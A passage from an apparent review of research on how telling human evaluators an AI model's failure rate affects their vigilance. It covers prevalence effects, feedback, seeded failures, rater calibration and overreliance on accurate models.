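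The two-threshold account may be incomplete. It assumes that anyone who gives up searching answers that there is no target. But people raise many false alarms when targets are common, which suggests that some stop looking and guess from the rate. That would make a stated rate more dangerous, because a tired evaluator could use it to make a plausible guess about any output she hasn't finished checking.

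### How large the shift is

The best estimate comes from *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a low prevalence, mostly between 2% and 5%, with a medium one of around 50%. The decision threshold was 1.80 standard deviations higher at low prevalence (g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46; the sign is negative because the paper subtracts the low-prevalence value from the medium one). If thresholds follow a bell curve, the average person at low prevalence is more reluctant to flag a target than about 96% of people at medium prevalence.

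Sensitivity (d′) was only 0.13 standard deviations higher at medium prevalence than at low prevalence, and the confidence interval (−0.11 to 0.37) included zero. People at low prevalence could tell targets from everything else about as well as people at medium prevalence, but they called fewer things targets.

Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the shift between novices and professionals such as radiologists, so job experience does not seem to protect against it. The shift also did not differ reliably between medical images and other stimuli (letters, objects or simulated baggage). It grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each extra percentage point of difference in prevalence between the two conditions.

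The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts (p = 0.013), which often means that small studies with weak results went unpublished, but Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the tasks are the more likely reason. They also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. They still predict that a new study would find a shift of between 0.10 and 3.50 standard deviations, so the shift would almost certainly be in the same direction but could be very small.

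The shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they were right than in studies that gave no feedback. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people quickly learn to expect nothing. Summaries after each block of trials did not make the shift larger, but all six of those estimates came from one publication, which is too little evidence to conclude that a weekly accuracy report is harmless.

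These studies varied the actual number of targets. Briefing evaluators on the failure rate changes what they know but not the share of bad outputs. The meta-analysis therefore shows that rare failures are easy to miss, but it can't show whether stating the rate makes evaluators miss more.

### Stating the rate while the true rate stays the same

The experiment closest to the question kept the true rate the same and varied whether people knew it in advance. Observers had 15 seconds to decide whether a display of 25 shapes contained a symmetrical T among lopsided ones. If they said yes, they had to click on it. Each observer did four blocks of 80 displays on each of four days. The target was present in 10%, 35%, 65% or 90% of the displays in a block, with one block at each rate, in random order.

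On two of the four days, the screen showed the target rate before each block, and the experimenter explained what the number meant. On the other two, observers learned only that some blocks would have more targets than others. On all four days, they found out after every display whether they were right and how many points they had earned. Twenty-two people took part, and the researchers analysed the 17 who did better than chance throughout.

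Telling observers the rate exaggerated the ordinary prevalence effect at both ends of the range. At 10% prevalence, observers had a higher decision threshold on days when they were told the rate than on days when they had to work it out. At 35% and 65%, being told made little difference. At 90%, they reported more targets when they were told the rate.

Announcing a 10% rate led people to report fewer targets, although the researchers had expected them to report more. In gambling studies, people tend to act as if an unlikely outcome were likelier than it is when they read its odds, and less likely than it is when they learn the odds by playing. If visual search worked the same way, announcing the rate should have increased reports. Because the result contradicted the researchers' expectation, there is some reassurance that it isn't just what they hoped to see.

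There was only weak evidence that the announcement affected how long people searched. The best-fitting statistical model of search times included an effect of knowing the rate, but the data favoured it only about two to one over a model without that effect. Eye tracking showed that observers looked at about as many different shapes whether or not they knew the rate. The evidence that stating a low rate changes people's decision threshold is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes them stop searching early.

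A further comparison weakens the case against telling people the rate. Observers who weren't told the rate learned it as they went along, which earlier research suggests takes about 20 to 50 trials, and each block had 80. So the researchers compared the second half of the untold blocks, when people had had time to learn, with the first half of the told blocks, when people had little to go on except the announcement. At 10% prevalence there was no longer a clear difference.

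The announcement may therefore only have sped up learning that would have happened anyway. If so, the untold observers caught more targets early on because they didn't yet know how rare targets were. But half a block at 10% prevalence contains only about four targets, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest remaining difference. The comparison was also between people who had just done 40 trials and people who were starting fresh.

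Another weakness is that everyone began with a session in which they weren't told the rate and then alternated, so people had on average more practice when they knew it. The researchers found no discernible difference between the first and second sessions without the rate, which suggests that practice mattered little. But the experiment tested only 17 people looking for letters, so it is limited evidence about what happens to someone reviewing code or clinical notes.

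### Making misses expensive

The same experiment also varied how heavily misses counted in the scoring. On half the days, misses and false alarms were equally bad. On the others, a miss was about 20 times as bad. By the threshold formula given earlier, an observer with d′ = 2 at 10% prevalence should then lower her threshold from 1.10 to about −0.39, and so report a target even when the evidence leans slightly against one.

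Observers lowered their thresholds when misses were heavily penalized, whatever the prevalence, but not by enough. Given the points at stake, they still acted as if targets were rarer than they were. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) had found that people could reach the best threshold when misses carried a high penalty. The difference may be due to practice or to how well people understood the points.

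Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, also found that rewards can partly offset rarity. People detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards varied between targets than when all targets earned the same. When rare targets earned more than common ones, prevalence had a stronger effect than reward.

An organisation that states a low failure rate should therefore also say how much harm a miss would do, and preferably make the evaluator's incentives match that harm. It shouldn't expect the warning to cancel the effect of the number completely. A written warning could well have less effect than points given after every trial, which are a much more vivid reminder of how much a miss matters.

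### When rarity makes people flag more

Rarity can also make people more willing to flag. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and judged whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. They never found out whether their answers were right.

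The researchers called this prevalence-induced concept change, and it also occurred with judgments more like rating AI output. In one version, participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed scientific studies. When unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. A rater who decides whether a chatbot's answer is misleading or harmful also applies an imprecise standard to a piece of text.

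Participants widened what they counted as blue even when Levari and colleagues told them at the outset that blue dots would become less common. They also did so when told to judge the same colour the same way throughout, and adding a $10 reward for each of the five most consistent participants did not prevent it.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, investigated why rarity narrows people's idea of a target in some experiments and widens it in others. Their 51 online participants judged the same kind of dots, first with 50% from the blue half and then with 10%. Each person did the task once with feedback after every dot and once without. When blue became rare, people called fewer dots blue if they had feedback and more if they didn't. In both cases d′ stayed about the same.

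Lyu and colleagues suggest that people monitor whatever information they have. Without feedback, a person can track only how often she says yes. When that number drops, she may suspect that she has become too strict, so she loosens her standard. With feedback, she can also see her mistakes. When targets are rare, more of those mistakes are false alarms, so she becomes stricter.

A second experiment, with 48 people and shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded, complicates this. Feedback again made people stricter when targets became rare. But people who started with the feedback version showed no widening after the feedback stopped. They seem to have carried over what they had learned about how rare the targets were.

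Most later researchers agree that feedback matters, but it is less clear that people flag more without it. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) tested this by having 106 people search for a T among Ls with feedback and 98 without it. The table compares the results with those from other tasks, including some that Caruso and colleagues or Lyu and colleagues reviewed.

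| Task | Rare targets, feedback after every trial | Rare targets, no feedback | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging blue dots | Fewer flags | More flags | Lyu and colleagues |
| Judging rounded shapes | Fewer flags | More flags, but no change if feedback came first | Lyu and colleagues |
| Classifying skin lesions | Fewer flags | Slightly more flags | Caruso and colleagues |
| Searching for a T among Ls | More misses | No reliable change in misses, more false alarms | Cox |
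| Matching fingerprints | Fewer flags | No change | Lyu and colleagues |
| Matching unfamiliar faces | More misses | No low-prevalence effect | Caruso and colleagues |
| Spotting road hazards | More misses | No low-prevalence effect | Caruso and colleagues |
| Identifying cancerous blood cells | Fewer flags | No reliable change | Caruso and colleagues |

In half of these tasks, removing feedback only stopped people from becoming stricter. The meta-analysis is even less favourable because, taken at face value, it implies that people searching without feedback still became stricter by at least 0.8 standard deviations on average. Its average shift of 1.80 standard deviations combines studies with and without feedback, and the two groups differ by 0.97. But the 0.97 is a rough estimate, and the true difference could be almost twice as large, which would leave little or no shift without feedback.

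### What a stated rate might do without feedback

Evaluators of AI output probably get little feedback on individual judgments. This is an inference, but Lyu and colleagues give a good reason to expect it in many real jobs, because anyone with the information for perfect feedback would not need to do the task. Seeded failures are an exception, because the organisation already knows the right answer. In letter searches, the low-prevalence effect shrank when trials with known targets and feedback were scattered through the session, though mainly for the kinds of target in those trials.

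None of these experiments tested how a stated rate affects people who evaluate AI output without feedback, so this effect also has to be inferred. Suppose a reviewer has flagged nothing in 60 outputs. If she doesn't know the failure rate, she may wonder whether she is missing things and look harder at the doubtful cases. If her briefing gives a rate of 1%, she knows that finding nothing is normal, because at that rate more than half of all runs of 60 outputs contain no failure. Knowing the rate would remove her reason for doubt, as earlier feedback seems to have done for the people judging rounded shapes.

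If this is right, the told-rate experiment with the letter Ts understates the harm. The observers who weren't told the rate got feedback after every display, so they soon learned how rare the targets were and became as strict as those who were told. Reviewers who get no feedback might never learn this, so the difference between briefed and unbriefed reviewers could last as long as they do the job. Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021) found that, without feedback, small differences in the initial instructions had a major effect on search.

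A result from Levari and colleagues suggests otherwise. They warned participants that blue dots would become less common, and the participants' idea of blue widened anyway. Levari and colleagues think that people judge each item by comparing it with recent ones, so a purplish dot looks bluer after a long run of purple ones. If so, knowing the rate won't stop the widening, and stating it would remove little of the extra vigilance. But their warning gave no number, and their participants weren't trying to find a right answer. An experiment that gave some evaluators an exact rate and others no rate, with no feedback for either group, would help to settle whether doubt or comparison causes the widening.

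Even if a stated rate prevents the widening, the loss may be modest. Without feedback, Cox's participants raised more false alarms at low prevalence but did not miss reliably fewer targets, so preventing the widening would mostly spare the organisation wasted checks. The loss would matter more for failures that shade into acceptable output, such as a slightly misleading summary, than for invented citations, because a citation either exists or doesn't.

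It is also unclear whether reviewers of AI output become more vigilant when they get no feedback. In Anthropic's permission-prompt study, testers refused the dangerous command less often late in a session than early on, the opposite of what a widening concept would predict. Boredom or habit could explain the drop. Informal feedback could too, since a tester who approves dozens of commands and sees nothing go wrong has some evidence that commands are safe. Reviewers of code or of an agent's actions may get much of this evidence, while someone who rates chatbot answers and never hears about them again gets almost none.

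The effect of a stated rate should also depend on what the evaluator believed before. Most of these experiments compare rare targets with a condition in which about half the displays contain one. Any realistic failure rate is a reason to be less vigilant if the evaluator expected 50%, but few people who use a good model assume that half its answers are wrong. A rater who believes that the model never invents citations would take a stated rate of 2% as a warning and should flag more.

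## The case for experience: what people see outweighs what they are told

On the third view, a briefing mostly doesn't change how people work, or not for long, whereas both earlier views assume that it does. An evaluator hears the briefing once, but she judges hundreds of outputs and gets a sense from them of how often the model fails. If that sense sets her threshold for flagging an output, neither a low stated rate nor a warning will much change how many failures she catches. An organisation that wants her to catch more then has to change the outputs she sees.

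### How people learn the rate

People can learn a rate quite accurately from experience. Ishibashi and colleagues had 15 people search simulated luggage X-rays for guns and knives, in blocks of 300 bags where 6%, 50% or 94% contained a weapon. Nobody told them the rates, but they found out after each bag whether they were right. When later asked to estimate the three rates, they answered 7%, 55% and 92% on average. They also showed the usual low-prevalence effect, missing 15% of the weapons at the lowest rate and 2% at the highest.

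This sense of the rate builds up slowly. Wolfe and Van Wert, who proposed the two-threshold account, gradually lowered the share of bags with weapons from 100% to zero over 500 trials, then raised it again over the next 500. People's misses, search times and decision thresholds followed the rate but lagged behind it. From the lag, they estimated that people average over about the last four dozen trials. In Ishibashi and colleagues' luggage task, the share of weapons in the last 10 bags had no reliable effect on how long people searched. In their letter search, which had more data, the share of targets in the last 10 trials had a small effect, about 3 milliseconds for each percentage point. They concluded that each trial shifts a person's estimate slightly, and they suspect that recent trials count most.

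A rater who spends two minutes on each output gets through 48 in only 96 minutes. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, suggest that people build their own estimate from direct experience and that indirect information, such as a cue, cannot override it. This would explain why announcing the 10% rate in the told-rate experiment made no clear difference once the observers who weren't told had had 40 displays to learn it from.

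### Setting cues against experience

Lau and Huang (2010) tested what happens when a cue and experience disagree. According to Ishibashi and colleagues, Lau and Huang told observers that one background colour meant a 50% chance of a target and another meant 10%. This was true in some blocks, but in others the real rate was the same for both colours. The colours changed how long people searched before giving up, but the share of targets they missed followed the real rate. In two further experiments the colours were always accurate, and misses still followed the overall rate in the block.

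Ishibashi and colleagues thought Lau and Huang might have missed an effect by focusing on errors and testing only rates up to 50%. They ran another luggage task with 15 people, in which a symbol before each bag showed the true chance of a weapon. In a block where 20% of bags had a weapon, one symbol meant a 50% chance and the other 6%. In a block where 80% did, the symbols meant 50% and 94%.

The symbols had a modest effect on search time. People gave up sooner after the 6% symbol than after the 50% symbol, and they searched longest after the 94% symbol. But they searched longer after the 50% symbol in the 80% block than in a block where half the bags had weapons, even though the next bag was equally likely to have one. The symbols did not reliably change misses. Their only reliable effect on errors was in the 20% block, where false alarms rose from 1% after the 6% symbol to 2.4% after the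 50% symbol.

This is weaker evidence against briefings than it looks. Nobody told these observers what the symbols meant, so they had to work it out from experience, and on average they thought the 6% symbol meant 13%. Each also saw only about 12 weapons after that symbol, so the experiment could easily have missed a real change in how many they overlooked.

In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (Tai, Grange and Honey, 2026), 48 students played firefighters who had to find explosive gas cylinders among harmless ones in a virtual building. Half trained in buildings with about two explosive cylinders out of 25, and half in buildings with about six. The researchers then told everyone, truthfully, whether the next buildings would have far fewer, a similar number or a lot more. People who had trained with six and now faced two removed more harmless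 cylinders than people who had faced two all along, so the briefing did not undo what they had learned in training.

The excess was in false alarms, though, and organisations that evaluate AI output usually worry more about misses. Misses were rare in every group, so the experiment could not show whether people used to few hazards would keep missing them after a warning to expect many. Ignoring the briefing may also have been sensible, because removing a harmless cylinder took only a few seconds, whereas leaving an explosive one meant failing the task.

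### Where the strong version fails

Godwin and colleagues found that people can expect different rates for different kinds of case, which they could not do if they simply averaged over their last four dozen cases. Sixteen people searched pairs of displays for a T. One display in each pair had a 95% chance of containing a T and the other a 5% chance, always in the same order, so half of all displays had a target. People were still less likely to report a T in the 5% displays. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the rare Ts just as soon but more often failed to recognise them.

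The gap was about three times as large, in log-odds, when the Ts in the two displays had different colours. In that version, seeing many common Ts gave people no practice at recognising the rare ones. Expectation and repetition therefore both matter. Participants learned the pattern from the displays, so the experiment does not show that a briefing would have worked as well. It does suggest that evaluators can apply a separate rate to each recognisable group of outputs, which they would have to do to use a description of a model's weak spots.

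A later study also contradicts Lau and Huang. In *Probability Cueing Influences Miss Rate and Decision Criterion in Visual Searches*, Ishibashi and Kita (2014) found that cues about the chance of a target did change misses and the decision threshold. Tai and colleagues mention an experiment in which cueing an extremely low prevalence, such as 3%, raised misses and lowered false alarms. Lau and Huang's lowest cue was 10%, so perhaps a cue has to be more extreme to affect misses.

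How people are told the rate probably matters too. In both Lau and Huang's study and the luggage study, the chance of a target could change from one display to the next. In the told-rate experiment, one number applied to a whole block, and announcing a low rate did raise the decision threshold. A briefing about a model's failure rate is much more like that announcement than like a symbol that changes every few seconds.

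The biggest problem for the experience view is that experience may work only with feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) analysed 2,080 pairs of consecutive sessions on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. In each session, users sorted 80 skin lesions into melanomas and harmless moles. Either 20% or 50% were melanomas, and users got feedback either after every image or not at all. Nobody told them the rate.

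After a 20% session with feedback, users were stricter in their next session, and after a 50% session with feedback they were more lenient. Their d′ barely changed. The shift lasted through the second half of the next session, and a longer gap between sessions did not reliably weaken it. But sessions without feedback had no significant effect on the threshold in the next session, and within those sessions users were no stricter at 20% (16 melanomas and 64 moles) than at 50%.

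A stated rate may make people stricter even without feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed two experiments in which 96 students looked for blasts, a type of cancerous white blood cell. The students got no feedback during the main task, but before each block the researchers told them what share of the images showed blasts. They missed more blasts as blasts became rarer, and at 10% prevalence they missed 51%.

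Students who were told the rate but got no feedback missed more rare targets, while Wolfe's users, who had neither feedback nor a stated rate, did not. The comparison is rough because the images and the people differed, the students had practised with feedback beforehand, and every group of students was told the rate. Still, it supports the earlier suggestion that a low stated rate could do lasting harm when raters get no feedback. The experience view is more convincing for evaluators who do get feedback.

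### Blocks rich in failures

If experience with feedback sets people's thresholds, an organisation can choose that experience. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried this in 2007. People screened 1,000 simulated bags without feedback, and 2% of the bags contained a target. Ten times during the screening, they did a block of 40 bags with feedback, and half of those bags contained targets. Their miss rate was no higher for the 2% bags than in the feedback blocks. False alarms rose and d′ stayed about the same, so they apparently kept the lenient threshold they had learned in the blocks.

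Two later studies used such blocks with cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer, and with airport screeners. In both, the decision threshold fell and d′ also improved. Chen and Howe think d′ improved because rarity had lowered it in those tasks, so the blocks could restore it.

Special blocks take time. In the 2007 experiment, they added 400 bags to 1,000, or 40% more work. Chen and Howe say that the effect wears off over a few dozen trials, while Wolfe's skin-lesion users kept their new threshold for at least 80. An organisation would have to test its own evaluators to find out how often to repeat the blocks.

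### Seeded failures

An organisation can scatter the extra failures through the ordinary work instead of grouping them in blocks. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues compared the two methods in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). Their 102 students searched 250 displays for a T, which was present in 10% of them, and got no feedback. Half of the students also searched a block of 50 extra displays, 25 of them with a T. The others got 50 extra displays, all with a T, at random points among the 250. Both groups got feedback on the extra displays. Both found more of the targets in the 250 ordinary displays than in a session without extra displays, and the two methods worked about equally well.

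False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition, so the students seem to have become better at finding targets, not just more willing to report them. But false alarms were so rare that Becker and colleagues could not calculate d′ or c, and a modest shift in the students' threshold for reporting a target could have gone unnoticed.

The gains were moderate. In an experiment with 81 students and two possible targets, a T and an O, the share of real targets found rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. It rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the target that made up 80% of the seeds and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, though this smaller increase could be due to chance.

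Eye tracking helps to explain the difference. In an experiment with 24 items per display, adding seeds led people to look first at items that resembled the often-seeded target. The share of targets they missed because they never looked at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. They looked at about as many items as they did without seeds (16.8 and 16.5), so the seeds had not made them search more thoroughly.

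This explains why 67 students who saw only one of the two targets as a seed got much better at finding that target but no better at finding the other. If the same holds for text, seeding a rater's queue with invented citations should help her catch invented citations but not wrong negations. Becker and colleagues think that varied examples from one broad category, such as weapons, might help people find other items in that category, but they did not test this.

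Seeds helped even without feedback, at least for the often-seeded target. That seems to conflict with Wolfe's finding about skin lesions, but someone who finds a T can see that she is right, while someone who calls a lesion a melanoma may be wrong and never learn it. Feedback on seeds is therefore probably more valuable for failures that require judgment, such as a misleading summary, than for failures the evaluator can confirm herself.

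Airports already seed failures on a large scale. Many countries require a system called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners at once when they have caught one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that had not. But performance data from the system are classified, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it helps or which settings work best.

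### When seeds did not beat a second reader

Chen and Howe wanted to improve breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. They thought it might be better for one person to read each image and use the time saved to read seeds. They tested this in the laboratory, mostly with students. In the double-reading condition, pairs of observers searched noisy images for a T that appeared 4% of the time. In the seeded condition, each observer saw half as many real images, plus enough seeds to raise the rate to 44%. The researchers told observers about the seeds and why they were there. Other participants reviewed the flagged images.

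Participants caught more targets with the seeded procedure (odds of about 9 to 1 that the difference was real) but probably also raised more false alarms (6 to 1). The evidence for a higher d′ was weak, at about 3 to 1. In a second experiment, the targets were blurry discs that looked more like tumours. The hit rate rose again, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, with no sign of a higher d′. Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial.

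They compared seeds with a second reader, not with nothing, so their result does not show that seeds are useless. Many AI outputs get only one reviewer, if any. The result does show that when failures look much like sound outputs, seeding may mainly lower the decision threshold, and someone then has to deal with the extra false alarms. It also suggests that organisations can be open about seeding. Observers in the first experiment knew that most of the targets were fake, yet they still searched longer before reporting that there was no target (23 seconds instead of 14).

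### What seeding costs

The number of seeds needed is easy to calculate. If a share p of real outputs contain a failure and the organisation wants evaluators to see a share q, then

seeds per real output = (q − p) / (1 − q)

The table applies this to the 1.47% hallucination rate in the clinical notes. It assumes an evaluator with d′ = 2 who sets her threshold to minimise errors at the hallucination rate she sees, so it shows the most that seeding could achieve by moving the threshold alone.

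| Failure rate she sees | Seeds per 1,000 real outputs | Real failures caught | False alarms per 1,000 real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47% (no seeds) | 0 | 14% | 1 |
| 5% | 37 | 32% | 7 |
| 10% | 95 | 46% | 18 |
| 25% | 314 | 67% | 60 |
| 50% | 971 | 84% | 156 |

The first seeds help far more per review than later ones. With 95 seeds, she catches about 7 of the 15 real failures instead of 2, and each extra failure caught takes about 20 more reviews and adds 3 or 4 false alarms. Going from 314 seeds to 971 catches only 2 or 3 more failures, and each takes more than 250 extra reviews. By the same arithmetic, a second reviewer who works independently and flags just as rarely would raise the share caught from 14% to only 25%. That would take 1,000 extra reviews but add only 2 false alarms. Real evaluators may shift less than the table assumes.

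Seeds also have to look like real failures. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, point out that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic because of visual artefacts or implausible scenarios, which could make the system less effective. A screener who has learned to spot the artefacts can catch projected guns without getting better at finding real ones, so her scores would overstate her skill.

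The same could happen with AI output if someone writes the seeds by hand in a style that differs from the model's. Real failures that earlier reviewers confirmed would be harder to recognise as seeds, but they include only the kinds of failure that someone has already caught.

### Making a miss matter

Another way to change evaluators' experience is to change what happens when they miss something. The evidence on rewards is mixed. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards partly offset rarity even though they were only points towards entries in a £25 lottery, so rewards don't have to be large. But Hadjipanayi and colleagues note that two other teams' results contradict those of Navalpakkam and colleagues. In another study, people collected several kinds of target from each display with no time limit. They preferred the most valuable kind even when it was the rarest, so rewards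 may work better when people aren't in a hurry.

Telling people that they are missing a lot can have a large effect. In Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota's *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), volunteers without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which showed a cancer. After each block, one group of 20 read made-up feedback that most people missed 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%. This group missed fewer cancers than a group that got no feedback, but raised more false alarms. Its decision threshold was nearly two standard deviations lower (d = 1.97), about the size of the average effect of prevalence in the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues. Flattering feedback had no effect.

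In a second experiment, the researchers also told people, falsely, that they were raising too many false alarms. With this added feedback, false alarms still rose, but misses no longer fell reliably. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012) had earlier reported more hits and more false alarms after feedback that exaggerated people's misses.

These results count against the experience view, because participants responded strongly to statements that their own experience did not support. A statement about a person's own misses may be more persuasive than one about how common targets are. An organisation shouldn't lie to its evaluators, and they probably wouldn't believe the lie for long. But if it seeds failures, it can truthfully tell each evaluator what share of them she missed.

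A plain description of the stakes also worked. Kunar and colleagues had 20 people read a factual passage about mammograms and another 20 read one that stressed the harm of wrong diagnoses and said that the research might help save lives. The second group missed fewer cancers (d = 0.87), with no detectable increase in false alarms. Their passage also said that nearly 8 in 1,000 mammograms screen positive, well below the 4% in the experiment. So stressing the harm reduced misses even alongside a low stated rate, although the groups were small and the result needs repeating. Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses in a letter search but not in mammograms, perhaps because people already took the mammograms seriously.

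### Balanced feedback and recalibration

Epping and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a field experiment with 290 DiagnosUs users who looked for blasts. A third of the images had known answers, and users got feedback and prize points only on those. Blasts appeared in 20% of the other images, which were the ones the organisation wanted labelled. The researchers set the share of feedback images showing blasts at either 20% or 50%, and asked users for either a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

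When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, individual users missed 35–40% of the blasts in the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. When 50% did, users missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer. Yet the balanced feedback raised the share of blasts across all the images users saw only from 20% to 30%. The shift in errors is easier to understand if people learn mainly from cases with feedback, as Wolfe's results suggest.

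Several raters may not correct one another's mistakes if they all share the same bias. If each rater has a 40% chance of catching a failure, and they judge independently, a majority vote of three catches it 35% of the time and a majority vote of seven only 29%. Epping and colleagues found in the students' data that, at 10% prevalence, individuals missed slightly more than half the blasts and a majority vote of seven missed even more.

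Probabilities are more useful than votes because they can be corrected afterwards. A rater who thinks that an output has a 36% chance of containing a failure will pass it if she has to answer yes or no, and her doubt is lost. If she reports the 36%, the organisation can compare her probabilities with the truth on items whose answers it knows, and then adjust the rest. Epping and colleagues did this in log-odds, the natural logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability:

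corrected log-odds = α × reported log-odds + β

β moves all the probabilities up or down, and an α above 1 spreads them further apart. The researchers fitted both to the images with known answers.

Suppose nine raters give an AI answer an average probability of 36%, and the known items yield α = 2 and β = 2.25. (These values are invented, but in one of the researchers' datasets about 75% of the images with average ratings between 29% and 43% were blasts.) The log-odds of 36% are ln(0.36/0.64), or −0.58. Multiplying by α and adding β gives 1.10, or a probability of 75%, so the organisation now flags the answer. The same calculation changes the log-odds of an answer with an average of 10% from −2.20 to −2.14, so that answer stays at about 10% and passes.

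With these values, applying the correction after the raters have finished has the same effect on decisions as flagging every answer rated above about 25% instead of 50%. It doesn't change which answers look most suspicious, so it can't raise d′.

When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, a simple vote of nine users missed 28% of blasts, and averaging their probabilities missed fewer. Correcting each user's probabilities, averaging them and then correcting the average reduced the misses to about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Of the image-recognition models the researchers trained on the labels, those trained on these corrected labels missed the fewest blasts.

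Correcting individuals alone did harm, raising their misses to 58% while lowering their false alarms to about 3%. The threshold formula would lead us to expect this. When only a fifth of images show blasts, an honest and well-calibrated person who finds the images hard will rarely be more than 50% sure that one shows a blast. The average of such cautious answers is also low, even though nine independent hints of a blast are much stronger evidence than one. The second correction accounts for the greater strength of combined evidence. Epping and colleagues did not test it without the first, so it isn't clear whether correcting individuals contributes anything.

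The method should suit organisations that have several raters score each output and already include some items with known answers. It is less useful when a single reviewer has to approve or reject something on the spot. It also can't correct for raters who quit early, which was hardly possible in an experiment that showed one cell at a time. A rater who stops reading before she reaches the mistake would report a probability near zero, and no sensible correction would turn that into a flag.

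## Does knowing a model errs help people find its errors?

The simplest briefing is a single figure for the whole model, such as "it is right 95% of the time". This figure can't show evaluators where the errors are, but it could help by making them more alert, or do harm by making them trust the model too much. We can calculate how a sensible person should use the figure, and the result is not encouraging.

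### How sure an evaluator must be to override a model

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right 75% of the time. Before the evaluator examines the model's answer, the odds that it is right are 3 to 1. By Bayes' rule, she should pick the other answer only if she finds evidence more than 3 times as likely to turn up when the model is wrong as when it is right. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the evidence has to be more than 99 times as likely.

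Few people have evidence that strong. Someone who gets 55% of such questions right without help, and can't tell which ones, has evidence with a ratio of 55 to 45, or about 1.2. If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, she should accept every answer from either model, even when the figure she is given is true and high. She will then be right as often as the model is, but she will catch none of its errors.

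An evaluator should still override the answers they have strong evidence about. The table uses the threshold formula given earlier, with both kinds of mistake counted as equally bad.

| The model is right | Evidence ratio needed | Errors caught at d′ = 2 | Errors caught at d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 3 | 67% | 27% |
| 90% of the time | 9 | 46% | 4% |
| 99% of the time | 99 | 10% | Almost none |

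A high accuracy figure also makes checking seem like a poor use of time. If each check takes five minutes and catches every error, an evaluator finds an error about every 20 minutes with the 75% accurate model and about every eight hours with the 99% accurate model.

An evaluator who only flags doubtful answers for others to settle can use a lower standard, because a needless flag does little harm compared with a missed error. The accuracy figure alone isn't enough to determine how much lower it should be.

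### People who knew the model was usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people judge answers from a model they know is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

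People first answered alone and were right 55% of the time. They then questioned the model and answered again, spending a median of about 7 minutes per question. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model.

Participants moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong. On average, the log-odds they gave its answer rose by 1.51 when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong, so the odds they gave a wrong answer more than doubled. Some of this increase was reasonable, because a person who starts out undecided and learns only that a model with 75% accuracy chose an answer should raise that answer's log-odds by ln 3, or 1.10. Compared with that increase, questioning the model lowered the log-odds people gave its wrong answers by only about 0.3. The comparison is rough because participants never learned the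 model's exact accuracy.

Each of the 192 participants saw one wrong answer from the model, and 72 ended up with the right answer, so they caught 37.5% of its errors. Their overall score implies that they also rejected, or stayed undecided about, roughly 18% of its right answers. Those rates give a d′ (a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones) of about 0.6. An evaluator with the same d′ who knew that the model was right 75% of the time and aimed to maximize accuracy would catch only about 6% of its errors and score just over 75%. The participants challenged the model more often, which lowered their accuracy but let them catch about six times as many errors.

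Only 40 of the 72 were real catches, in which people drew out contradictions or combined what they learned from different questions. In another 20, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the conversation, and the other 12 were mostly slips and lucky guesses. People therefore caught about 21% of the errors through scrutiny. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is wrong but consistent.

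Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. They moved less towards its answer (1.07 instead of 1.60) and were right more often when it was wrong, with no detectable loss when it was right. This analysis was exploratory, and the arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. It is still the study's most promising result for catching errors. The arguments may have helped because they gave people evidence to weigh that was specific to each question.

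The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged 48 questions on similar subjects. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question searching the web. Half also got GPT-4's list of points to research. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%.

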